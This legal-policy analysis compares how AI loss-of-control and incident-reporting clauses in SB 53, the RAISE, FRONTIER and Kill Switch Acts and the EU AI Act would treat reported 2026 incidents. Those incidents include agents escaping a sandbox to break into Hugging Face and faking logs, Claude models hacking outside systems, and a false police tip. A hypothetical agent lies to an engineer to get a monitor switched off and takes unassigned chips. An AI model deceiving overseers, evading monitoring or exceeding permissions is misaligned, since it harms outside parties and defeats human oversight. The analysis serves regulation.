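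A "demonstrable" increase in risk is one that can be proved, however small. If a developer could prove that a leaked password had raised the risk very slightly, the RAISE wording arguably required a report. SB 53's deception item adds "materially", which excludes tiny increases but raises the question of how to measure an increase. For example, a rise from one in ten million to one in a million is tenfold in relative terms, but it adds less than one in a million to the absolute risk.

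The baseline for judging whether risk has increased is also unclear. Suppose a developer has already told the state that its model often lies to monitoring tools. Another lie demonstrates nothing new, so the developer could say that the risk hasn't increased. A rival that had described its model as honest would have to report the same lie. Requiring a report is reasonable for the first incident, because it corrects a mistaken assessment, but the state might never hear about the tenth. A drafter can define the baseline as the risk stated in the developer's last assessment and require a running count of repeat incidents.

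### High-stakes settings

Limiting a definition to critical infrastructure or other high-stakes settings excludes trivial disobedience, such as an agent using the wrong font in a newsletter. The AI Kill Switch Act uses this limit for one of its four examples of loss of control. The Homeland Security Act, which it would amend, already defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that losing them would debilitate the country's security, economy or public health.

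That definition is helpful for a power grid, but the bill requires only a context "relating to" critical infrastructure. On a broad reading, an agent that orders stationery for a power company is working in such a context. The federal government's list of critical infrastructure sectors also includes commercial facilities, such as hotels and stadiums.

A more serious problem is that the same general-purpose model can be used in many settings. A model that runs a recipe website may also help operate a water plant. If it starts evading its developer's monitoring on the recipe website, that is just as useful for the plant's operators to know, even though the setting is trivial. Limits by setting therefore suit clauses about accidents better than clauses about evasion.

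For accidents, a drafter could replace the setting with what the model was able to do:

> The system had the ability to send commands to equipment whose failure could interrupt electricity, water or emergency medical care.

Engineers can check this against a list of permissions. It excludes the stationery and includes the water plant. It would miss an agent that gives a human operator bad advice, so the drafter would need to add advice if the clause is meant to cover it.

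### Events inside tests

If developers had to report everything they provoked in tests, they would have a reason to run fewer tests. If a model had 10,000 opportunities to lie to its monitors during an evaluation and was caught lying in 5% of them, the evaluation would produce 500 incidents. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act exclude these from the deception item.

Neither law applies the same exclusion to loss of control. This seldom matters under SB 53 because of its injury requirement. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model that breaks out of a test environment has arguably escaped control, and the developer would have 72 hours to report it even if the model did nothing else.

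The Kill Switch Act has the opposite problem, because its exclusion covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. According to TechRepublic, the bill followed reports of an OpenAI model exceeding the limits of a cybersecurity test. Read literally, the exclusion might exempt the kind of event that prompted the bill.

It is also hard to say where testing ends. A company that releases a model to 1% of its customers and measures the results could call that a structured test. An exclusion based on where the effects occurred, with a written plan, deals with both problems:

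> "Covered incident" does not include conduct during a test that the developer described in writing beforehand, if the conduct affected only systems listed in that description.

This wording still excludes the 500 lies but again covers an escape and a customer trial. However, a developer could list large parts of the internet as its test environment, so the clause should limit that environment to systems the developer controls or has permission to test.

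### Authorised conduct

Excluding authorised conduct removes cases in which a model followed instructions. The main difficulty is deciding whose permission counts. One example in the Kill Switch Act concerns a system altering safety restrictions "without the authorization of such developer or operator". Suppose a hospital, as the operator, tells its agent to switch off a restriction that the developer requires. The U.S. House of Representatives text could mean that the hospital's permission is enough or that the developer must also agree. A drafter could settle the matter by writing "both" or "either".

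General permissions are another problem. A developer could use its terms of service to authorise the model to take any step reasonably needed to finish a task, and then argue that nothing the model did was unauthorised. The permission may also come from someone with no right to give it, such as a criminal who authorises an agent he operates to break into a bank.

A narrower exclusion would apply only when someone entitled to control the affected system had permitted that particular kind of act beforehand. This would rule out permission from the criminal, who has no right to control the system, and permission through the terms of service, which isn't specific to the kind of act.

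SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activity. This keeps ordinary military and intelligence work out of a company's risk assessment. But if a model escaped its developer's control during a lawful government operation, lawyers could disagree about whether the risk came from the operation or the escape. Adding the words "that the government intended" would limit the exclusion to the operation.

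### Thirty days to correct a breach

The Kill Switch Act's 30-day correction period applies to a company's violations and doesn't narrow any definition. If an agent edits its tests, the edit is a covered incident that the company must report, no matter how quickly someone restores the tests. The provision can excuse only a small mistake in the report.

The bill excuses "de minimis" (trivial) violations, which gives companies limited relief from a vague clause. If a company decides in good faith that an event wasn't a loss of control and the Secretary of Homeland Security later disagrees, the failure to report may not be trivial. The company would have to show that it was, or hope that its good faith reduces the penalty. Congress could help such companies by starting the 30-day period when the Secretary tells them that a type of event counts as a loss of control.

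In another respect, the provision may excuse too much. It covers a trivial violation "or a technical defect that results in a violation", with no limit on how serious the violation caused by a defect can be. Suppose a software fault has disabled a company's shutdown mechanism for 11 months. On a literal reading, the company commits no violation if it repairs the fault within 30 days of finding it. The provision could even apply to an emergency order. If a defect prevented a shutdown and the company took the full 30 days to fix it, the company could avoid up to $600 million in penalties, at $20 million a day. A court might not accept that result, but Congress could rule it out by excluding emergency orders and failures of the shutdown mechanism from the provision.

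### Whether a harm floor acts too late

Anthropic's two proposals, a framework and a draft bill, have become the main example in the dispute over harm floors. The framework recommends defining catastrophic risk in line with SB 53. Like SB 53, it treats a loss of control as an incident only when death or bodily injury results. The draft bill would let the Commerce Department block a model only if the department persuaded a federal court that a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control created a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the floor.

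Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, explained the threshold in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that the threshold came directly from California law, that it didn't remove companies' liability or the government's other powers, and that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse. He also accepted that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

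Critics say the draft would make the government act too late. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Commerce would have to make a detailed case to a judge who gives no deference to the department or to independent evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer and users, but Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions on containment failures than those in the FRONTIER Act.

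The floor is only part of that complaint. It applies to a risk, so the government wouldn't have to wait for 50 people to die. The delay would come from having to prove that a risk is imminent when nobody can estimate its probability, because the side with the burden of proof usually loses when the evidence is that thin. The framework was more flexible. One of its options would let an agency seek remedies when an assessment found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", and it mentioned imminence only for emergency measures.

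The FRONTIER Act also uses "imminent", but defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A risk can be present today even if the disaster is years away. On that reading, "imminent" adds almost nothing, and the Secretary of Commerce could act much earlier than under Anthropic's draft, even though both have the same floor.

The objection that a harm requirement acts too late is strongest against the reporting rule. Under both SB 53 and Anthropic's framework, if a model spent a week ignoring every instruction to stop on its developer's own servers, the developer would not have to report a loss of control unless someone was hurt. Supporters of triggers without harm want officials to learn of such an incident before a worse one happens. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. Its framework would make companies report any unauthorised exfiltration of model weights, or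 malicious tampering with them, even if nobody was hurt, whereas SB 53 requires an injury for both. Neither requires an injury when a model deceives its developer in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Without an injury, Anthropic's framework would therefore cover a model that copied itself to an outside server, but not one that openly refused to stop while remaining on its developer's servers.

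Defenders of floors reply that without one, companies would have to report trivial incidents, and this is true under the Kill Switch Act's wording. But aviation shows that a trigger can be narrow without requiring harm. American aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an in-flight fire or a flight control failure, even if everyone lands safely. The rule works because it names events that a mechanic can recognise. An AI law could likewise require a report whenever a system keeps running for more than ten minutes after a valid stop instruction.

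The case for a high floor is stronger for orders that block a model. If a model earns $10 billion a year, the FRONTIER Act's provisional suspension of 45 days would cost its developer about $1.2 billion in revenue, before counting customers' losses. That is more than the $1 billion in damage at the floor, so a complete block would be worthwhile only to prevent a larger disaster or to save lives. If the possible disaster would cause $1 trillion in damage, a block would be worthwhile at any probability above about one in 800.

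Mowshowitz argues that frontier AI can cause irreversible mistakes, so the government should block a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards. If he is right about irreversibility, the trillion-dollar comparison is the relevant one, and waiting for a judge could do far more harm than a mistaken suspension. Anthropic's worry about abuse is also reasonable, because an official who could suspend any model on a guess about a tiny probability could threaten to suspend the models of a company the government disliked.

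By the same arithmetic, the floor should probably depend on how drastic the measure is. Suspending one customer's account, or cutting off a model's internet access for three days, is far less disruptive than withdrawing the whole model. Congress could allow those steps at the Kill Switch Act's floor of 10 deaths or $100 million, applied to risk instead of harm already done, and reserve the complete block for risks above 50 casualties or $1 billion.

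## Checking narrowed clauses against the incidents of 2026

Of the six cases used earlier, a clause ought to cover only one, an agent copying its own weights, and that case was invented. A drafter who has narrowed a clause should therefore also test it against the real events that made legislators want it, to check that it still covers them.

When Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, he pointed to OpenAI's models hacking Hugging Face, according to Politico. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office cited admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had broken into other companies' systems. A clause that excludes such events is too narrow by its own sponsors' standard.

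### Three incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model it never meant to release. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, largely to find answers to exercises they couldn't solve.

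OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in to 11–13 July. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's account mentions no injuries.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, and its security team stopped it and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI didn't work out that its models were probably responsible until 20 July, after an alert about something else its agents were doing.

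OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, on-call staff traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it.

Anthropic had a similar problem with a more mundane cause. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment was online. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) attributes the mismatch to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

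Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on 30 July, and two of the three companies hadn't noticed, according to the headline of Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026). The fourth dated from January, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed some. It then scanned roughly 481 million and found no other case as serious.

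The last incident is much milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it shouldn't have, and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

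The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it 81 days later, on 7 October, when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic considers this group of incidents minimal in impact and much less severe than the hacking cases. The police, who spoke of grieving families, may disagree. But a good clause in a law about catastrophe should cover the two sets of break-ins and can leave out the tip.

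### Six clauses, three incidents

Like the earlier test, the table assumes that every model and company is large enough to count. That is doubtful for Haiku, which belongs to Anthropic's line of small, cheap models.

| Clause | Hugging Face intrusion | Anthropic's cyber tests | False police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: catastrophic risk | Arguable: right conduct, uncertain scale | Arguable, but weaker | No |
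| SB 53: critical safety incident | Arguable: only if the agents deceived OpenAI or a catastrophic risk partly came true | Probably not: no injury and no concealment | No |
| Amended RAISE | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | No |
| FRONTIER Act: loss of control | Yes | Arguable | Arguable |
| Kill Switch Act: covered incident | Arguable: depends on the testing exclusion | Probably not: pursued the assigned goal | Probably not |
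| S. 2938: loss-of-control scenario | Yes | Yes: acted outside its intended scope | Yes: acted outside its intended scope |

The Hugging Face intrusion matches the conduct in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk because it was a cyberattack and the agents had evaded their developer's control. Nobody approved an attack on another company. A lawyer might call the on-call staff's review in June a form of human oversight, but it took place two weeks before the break-in.

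The difficulty is whether the incidents risked enough damage. The agents altered one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, although the change never reached its live service. Many businesses get models from Hugging Face, so a harmful change that got through could have spread widely. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether that amounts to a foreseeable and material risk of $1 billion in property damage. The argument is weaker for Anthropic's tests, each of which involved a single agent. A false tip isn't one of SB 53's four listed crimes and couldn't do damage on that scale.

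Nobody was hurt in any of the three incidents, so none is a loss-of-control incident under SB 53. The Hugging Face case might still qualify under the deception item, because agents used forged credentials to pass as administrators on OpenAI's systems. But fooling a login system may not count as deceiving a company, and the deception must also demonstrate a material increase in catastrophic risk. An official could cite OpenAI's description of the incident as a "warning shot" to argue that it did. Anthropic says Claude never tried to conceal what it had done in the company's tests, so the deception item probably doesn't apply there. Both cases might also fall under the item on harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true, but only if a court accepts that harm far below the threshold is enough.

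New York's amended RAISE Act copies these definitions, so the answers are the same. The original version would probably have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, because it didn't require the increase in risk to be material. Copying California's wording made it less certain that New York would hear about an escape like this one.

The FRONTIER Act correctly covers the most serious case because it requires no injury and has no testing exclusion for loss of control. Whether it covers the other two is unclear. In Anthropic's tests, the models did their assigned job but on the wrong computers. Lawyers could disagree about whether Anthropic had lost control of the models or had pointed them at the wrong target.

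The Kill Switch Act's loss-of-control item requires an unintended goal, and Anthropic found that its models "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given". If only the final goal counts, the models' hacking of three real companies was not a loss of control, even if the testing exclusion doesn't apply. For the false tip to count, Claude would need to have disobeyed an instruction, a murder inquiry would need to be a "high-stakes context", and the exercise would need to fall outside structured testing.

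S. 2938 covers everything, as it did most of the everyday malfunctions. Nobody would have had to report anything under it.

### Whether the escape was "outside" a test

The Hugging Face intrusion is the hardest case to decide under the Kill Switch Act. It would fit the definition if the Act had no testing exclusion. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal, which sounds like the goal their developer had set. But in August it reported that some agents had stopped thinking about their own exercises and were collecting access and credentials for the group, which nobody at OpenAI intended.

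A covered incident must, however, occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the U.S. House of Representatives bill defines only red-teaming.

OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the agents were still working through a fixed set of 898 exercises when they broke into Hugging Face, and that this is structured testing by any ordinary meaning. The bill requires a controlled environment only for red-teaming. The phrase "other structured testing" must add something to the exclusion, and it could add testing in an uncontrolled environment.

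The government could answer that "outside" refers to places as well as times, and Hugging Face's servers were never part of the test. It could also argue that "other structured testing" means testing of the same general kind as red-teaming, and so must be controlled too. Courts often interpret a general phrase by the specific examples before it, but less readily when there is only one example.

Even "controlled" has two meanings. If it means that the developer designed the environment to be isolated, a company keeps the exclusion however badly it implemented the isolation. If it means that the environment was actually isolated, the exclusion stopped applying on 8 July, when the agents reached the internet. Anthropic's environment would never have qualified under the second meaning, because it was online from the start.

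The bill's history doesn't help much. The print is stamped 13 July, the last day of the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI disclosed its involvement, so the drafters can't have written the exclusion to exempt or cover this escape. Lieu's later remarks show what he wanted the bill to do, but a court would give them little weight against the text.

The government has the better argument, since tests are excluded because their effects stay inside them. But a company facing $2 million a day would have a respectable defence. The exclusion suggested earlier, limited to the systems in the test plan, would remove that defence.

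The exclusion would help OpenAI less with the warnings it missed, because the activity in May came from training runs rather than tests. If the bill had been in force and its 15-day reporting period had started around 26 May, a report would have been due by about 10 June, a month before the break-in. Under the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline, it would have been due around 29 May. At the time, the report would have looked like the trivial kind that industry groups complain about, because nobody had lost anything.

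The May activity involved research models that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The Kill Switch Act may not cover models that no customer can use, so it might have missed the May activity for this reason too. This matters less for the July intrusion, which also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

SB 53 handles the escape better because its exclusion is narrower, covering only deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit. OpenAI's exercises were designed to elicit attacks on set targets, not deception of OpenAI, so the exclusion wouldn't apply. Lawyers would still have to argue about deception and material risk, but those arguments would concern what the agents did rather than what the company was doing at the time.

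Aclause that requires an "escape" would miss a British case. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise, it deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model did not escape, because the environment was open by design. A rule based on where the effects occurred would cover those nine runs, but it would have to refer to the tester's plan as well as the developer's, since a government body ran this test.

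### The EU's research exemption

The European Union may be the first to decide the question. Its AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October for information about the break-ins, and that lawyers immediately disputed its power to act. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry said it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it had escaped from a test.

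An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but can do so if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, although officially it was still assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A breach could cost a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

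The second theory is harder to defend than the official's, which regulates only what comes out of the laboratory. A case about risk assessment during internal research would regulate the laboratory itself, which the exemption seems to rule out and which the official said the Commission wouldn't do.

The text only partly supports the Commission. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the text defines that as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which an accidental escape is not. For OpenAI's unreleased research model, Scannell's reading is more natural. The Commission has a better case over GPT-5.6 Sol, though Sol played the smaller part in the break-in. The exemption covers only activity before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI's July disclosure contrasts Sol with a "pre-release" model, so Sol was probably already on sale.

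### Which narrowing devices pass both tests

A good device covers both sets of break-ins and excludes the everyday malfunctions from the earlier test, such as the agent that edited its tests and the one that deleted a customer's database. The table shows each device alone, without the other conditions that usually accompany it.

| Device | Hugging Face | Anthropic's cyber tests | Edited tests | Deleted database |
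|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has died or been injured | Missed | Missed | Left out | Left out |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable | Probably missed | Left out | Left out |
| Developer knew that the conduct was likely | Arguable | Missed | Covered | Arguable |
| Model pursued an unintended goal | Covered | Probably missed | Covered | Arguable |
| Exclusion for all structured testing | Arguable | Missed | No effect | No effect |
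| Exclusion only if effects stayed within the test plan | Covered | Covered | No effect | No effect |
| Cyberattack without meaningful human oversight | Covered | Covered | Left out | Probably left out |

The injury requirement excludes every serious incident here. A floor of 10 deaths or $100 million in damage that has already happened would probably exclude them too, although OpenAI's summary gives no dollar figure for Hugging Face's losses.

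The unintended-goal test is both too broad and too narrow. It covers an agent that cheats on a programming job but probably misses one that hacks a real company while carrying out its assigned task. A test of the developer's knowledge has much the same fault. It covers the cheating, because companies expect their models to cheat occasionally, but probably misses the hack, because Anthropic believed that its test environment was offline.

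Intent can still help investigators judge how serious an incident was. Anthropic altered one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, and Mythos 5 kept attacking while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. So its mistaken belief that it was in a simulation doesn't fully explain what it did. But Anthropic ran that experiment after the incident, and a required report can't be delayed until such results are available.

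The cyberattack condition does best. It appears in SB 53 already, where the harm threshold keeps it from applying to most attacks. For a reporting duty, a drafter could take it out from under the threshold and replace the undefined word "cyberattack":

> A frontier model gained access to a computer system belonging to someone other than its developer or user, without permission from anyone entitled to give it and without a person directing it to.

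This covers the break-ins at Hugging Face and at the companies in Anthropic's tests, but none of the five everyday cases. It doesn't cover the false tip, because a police website invites the public to fill in its form. It also wouldn't cover an agent that copied its weights to a server it had rented honestly, so weights need a separate item.

The wording would also have missed the warnings in May, when the agents were still mostly misusing OpenAI's own systems. A second item could cover a model that gets past a network restriction its developer set. That would cover the May activity, but might also cover some of the minor workarounds in Anthropic's October report, such as getting around the limits on a browsing tool. Those belong in a periodic count, with a separate report only when the model gets past a restriction meant to cut it off from the internet altogether.

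### What three incidents cannot show

Covering all the serious incidents in a short list is weak evidence that a clause works. A clause that covers only 37% of serious incidents would still cover all three incidents in a random sample of three about one time in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The incidents here are also ones that companies found and disclosed, not a random sample, and Anthropic's missed January case shows how much depends on where a company looks.

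Most of the details also come from the companies whose models misbehaved. OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate its models' behaviour and publish their own report, which makes OpenAI's account easier to trust. The assessment that the website incidents had minimal impact comes from Anthropic itself.

The break-ins are also alike in that all of them happened in cybersecurity tests, with safeguards off and models told to hack something. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) says Google has since reported that a Gemini model got into three companies' systems in the same kind of test. This similarity makes testing exclusions look more important than they may prove to be once agents cause serious trouble in ordinary use. OpenAI found that its standard production setup could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold,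 so the same clause might catch far fewer incidents among customers.

These cases also don't properly test the wording on oversight. None of the break-ins involved a customer approving an agent's actions without reading them, so they can't show how a court would treat a customer who did. A clause built around break-ins could also miss a model that evaded oversight by persuading an engineer to switch off its monitor, because that involves no hacking.

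## Applying a clause that is in force

If a model persuaded an engineer to switch off its monitor, its developer would have about two weeks under SB 53 to decide whether to tell the state, even though the model hadn't hacked anything. The law has been in force since January, so there is now almost a year of experience with its wording.

### One incident, from alert to report

Suppose a large developer uses an agent to speed up its own training software. On Friday 26 February 2027 the agent tells an engineer that a monitoring tool is corrupting its results, and she switches the tool off. In fact the tool works properly but slows the agent down. Over the weekend the agent finishes the job, using 300 chips that nobody had assigned to it. A colleague notices the chips on Monday 1 March. Nobody is hurt, and nothing has left the company's systems.

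The company should first pause the agent and copy the evidence to storage that the agent can't reach. It needs the full transcript, the message to the engineer, the monitor's settings, the chip records and the exact version of the model. SB 53 doesn't expressly require developers to keep incident records, since its five-year retention rule covers only what they redact from published documents. But a large developer must describe in its framework how it responds to critical safety incidents, and failing to follow the framework is itself a violation. A company that promised to keep transcripts and then lost them could owe a penalty even if the incident wasn't reportable.

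Next, the company compares the facts with each of the four items in the definition of a critical safety incident.

| Item | Facts | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies the weights, and death or injury results | Weights untouched, no injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that came true | Some wasted chip time | No |
| Loss of control causing death or injury | No injury, whatever "loss of control" means | No |
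| Deceiving the developer to defeat its controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | False message, monitor off all weekend | Depends on materiality |

According to the transcript, the agent tested the monitor at 2.10 pm on the Friday and recorded that the results were sound, but at 2.25 it told the engineer they were corrupt. An honest mistake would probably have left a different record, so the company can treat the message as deceptive without running experiments on the agent's motives. The exclusion for evaluations doesn't apply because the agent was doing real work.

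Materiality is harder to decide. A sensible baseline is the company's last risk assessment. Suppose it rated the model capable of a serious cyberattack and relied on the monitor to catch one. The agent removed that safeguard with one false message. But it attacked nobody, and the company can fix the weakness by requiring a second person to approve changes to the monitor. The case for reporting is stronger, because the item concerns risk rather than harm, and the assessment depended on a safeguard that failed. If a second monitor had kept running all weekend, the increase in risk probably wouldn't have been material.

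Whatever the company decides, it should write a short memo recording the facts known at the time, its answer on each item, the baseline it used, the best contrary argument and who made the decision. If it doesn't report, the memo will be its main defence. SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith but has no similar exception for failing to report, although the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

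The report itself can be brief. It has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use:

> On 26 February 2027, a frontier model in internal use falsely told an employee that a monitoring tool was corrupting results. She switched the tool off until 1 March. The model also used computing capacity that nobody had assigned to it. The company knows of no injury, copied weights or effect on outside systems. The incident qualifies because the company's risk assessment relied on this tool to detect cyberattacks by the model, and the model deceived the employee into disabling it.

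The 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident", which could mean 1 March, when the colleague noticed the chips; 4 March, when someone read the transcript; or 11 March, when the lawyers decided that the incident qualified. The report would be due on 16, 19 or 26 March respectively. 4 March seems the right starting date, because by then the company knew the facts that mattered, but filing by 16 March would meet the deadline on any of the three readings. If New York's amended RAISE Act also covers the model, its 72-hour deadline would probably fall on Sunday 7 March. The company could file a short report by then and amend it later.

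Once the agent has stopped, nobody is in imminent danger. If it had still been running with access to a hospital's equipment, the company might have had only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. But the 24-hour rule applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. If a model was about to cut off a hospital's power and had deceived nobody, SB 53 wouldn't require the company to report the danger until the first injury.

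### What the companies mean by "loss of control"

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published frameworks, so companies can evidently comply with the duty to publish one. Their compliance doesn't answer the earlier complaints of impossibility, which concerned duties that SB 53 doesn't impose. A company can write its own plan no matter how it interprets "loss of control".

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes loss of control in two ways. The first description covers an inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It expressly includes evading the controls of a developer or user, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This combines the European Code's description with most of SB 53's autonomy and evasion clauses. In the second description, evading control is something that loss of control "could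 result in" rather than a type of loss of control.

The agent that had its monitor switched off evaded the developer's controls, which fits the first description. But the company could have shut it down at any moment, so it's doubtful that the second applies.

The second description closely resembles the one in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the European Code. Several companies' frameworks may therefore have similar wording only because they borrowed from the same source. The details still differ, since METR's list of causes includes self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals, all of which OpenAI's omits.

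OpenAI also sorts models into three tiers by their capabilities. A tier 2 model can reliably evade several kinds of detection. At tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that a model is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI improving itself. The tiers help decide what safeguards a model needs, but they don't show whether a particular event was a loss of control.

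Anthropic groups loss of control with sabotage in its Frontier Compliance Framework. In its 2025 proposal for a federal law, it used the term "misaligned model autonomy" instead.

The other three companies' 2025 documents, published before SB 53 took effect, differed much more. Google DeepMind's September framework called for assessing whether a model understood its situation and could get around basic oversight well enough that the company couldn't rule out the model undermining human control. xAI's August framework used the term "loss of control" but relied on a score, requiring a lying rate below 50% on an honesty test called MASK. Meta's February framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but had no category for loss of control.

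An honesty score is much easier to check than OpenAI's descriptions, but the company couldn't use it to decide whether the message to the engineer was a loss of control. In a framework, a company describes how it plans to manage a risk it has defined for itself. A court interpreting SB 53 needn't adopt that definition, and a rival's framework may use a different one.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

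An early public dispute under SB 53 concerned wording about autonomy that a company had written itself. In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, its own policy on dangerous capabilities. As Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that this rating required extra safeguards against the model deceiving or sabotaging its developer, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

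OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, conceded that the policy's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any High cyber rating required the safeguards for internal use. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes.

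Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked the necessary autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks of autonomous work. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release.

That last argument is strong. A developer can change its framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days, so it has little excuse for unclear wording. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and a judge might well treat a framework the same way, even though it isn't a contract. SB 53's good-faith exemption wouldn't help the developer much, because it protects statements, not failures to follow the framework.

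OpenAI's position is also weak on the facts. It gave the model a High cyber rating because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. It was less cautious about autonomy, where it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. OpenAI's own report notes that U.S. government testers saw the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. This doesn't prove long-range autonomy, because the report doesn't specify how long a model must work independently to qualify, but it makes OpenAI's confidence harder to justify.

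In February, California's Attorney General, who alone can sue for penalties under SB 53, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Since then, no finding or fine over the release appears to have become public. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had complied with the same safeguard.

The Midas Project made a simpler allegation in September. According to Forlini (2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*), the group pointed out that OpenAI had published no risk tier for loss of control, or any other category, for the models it had released since May. OpenAI answered that it was confident it had complied and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project says the framework doesn't assess loss of control.

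Anyone can check whether OpenAI published a tier, so this allegation depends much less on interpretation. OpenAI can still point out that its framework promises tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". But when a large developer releases a new model, SB 53 also requires it to publish summaries of the assessments it makes under its framework. If OpenAI assessed loss of control under the framework, it should have published a summary, and if it made no assessment, it would need to explain why one wasn't practicable.

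### What officials have done

California's Office of Emergency Services runs the portal for incident reports. In May 2026 its page for the portal, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, listed what companies could submit and linked to the text of the law, but gave no examples of a reportable incident.

The clearest official view came at a legislative hearing on 10 August, where Cal OES's Jonathan Snow said the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the local news site Mission Local. The agency later told the site that SB 53 isn't meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

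Snow's answer is probably right about the items that require an injury, but it doesn't settle the deception item. He spoke before METR and Redwood Research reported in late August that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The faked logs are evidence of an attempt to defeat monitoring, though lawyers could still dispute whether it was material. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the incident wasn't reportable because the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion isn't that broad.

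Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the break-in. The investigation is a more serious step than a comment at a hearing, but it hasn't yet produced a public interpretation of the law.

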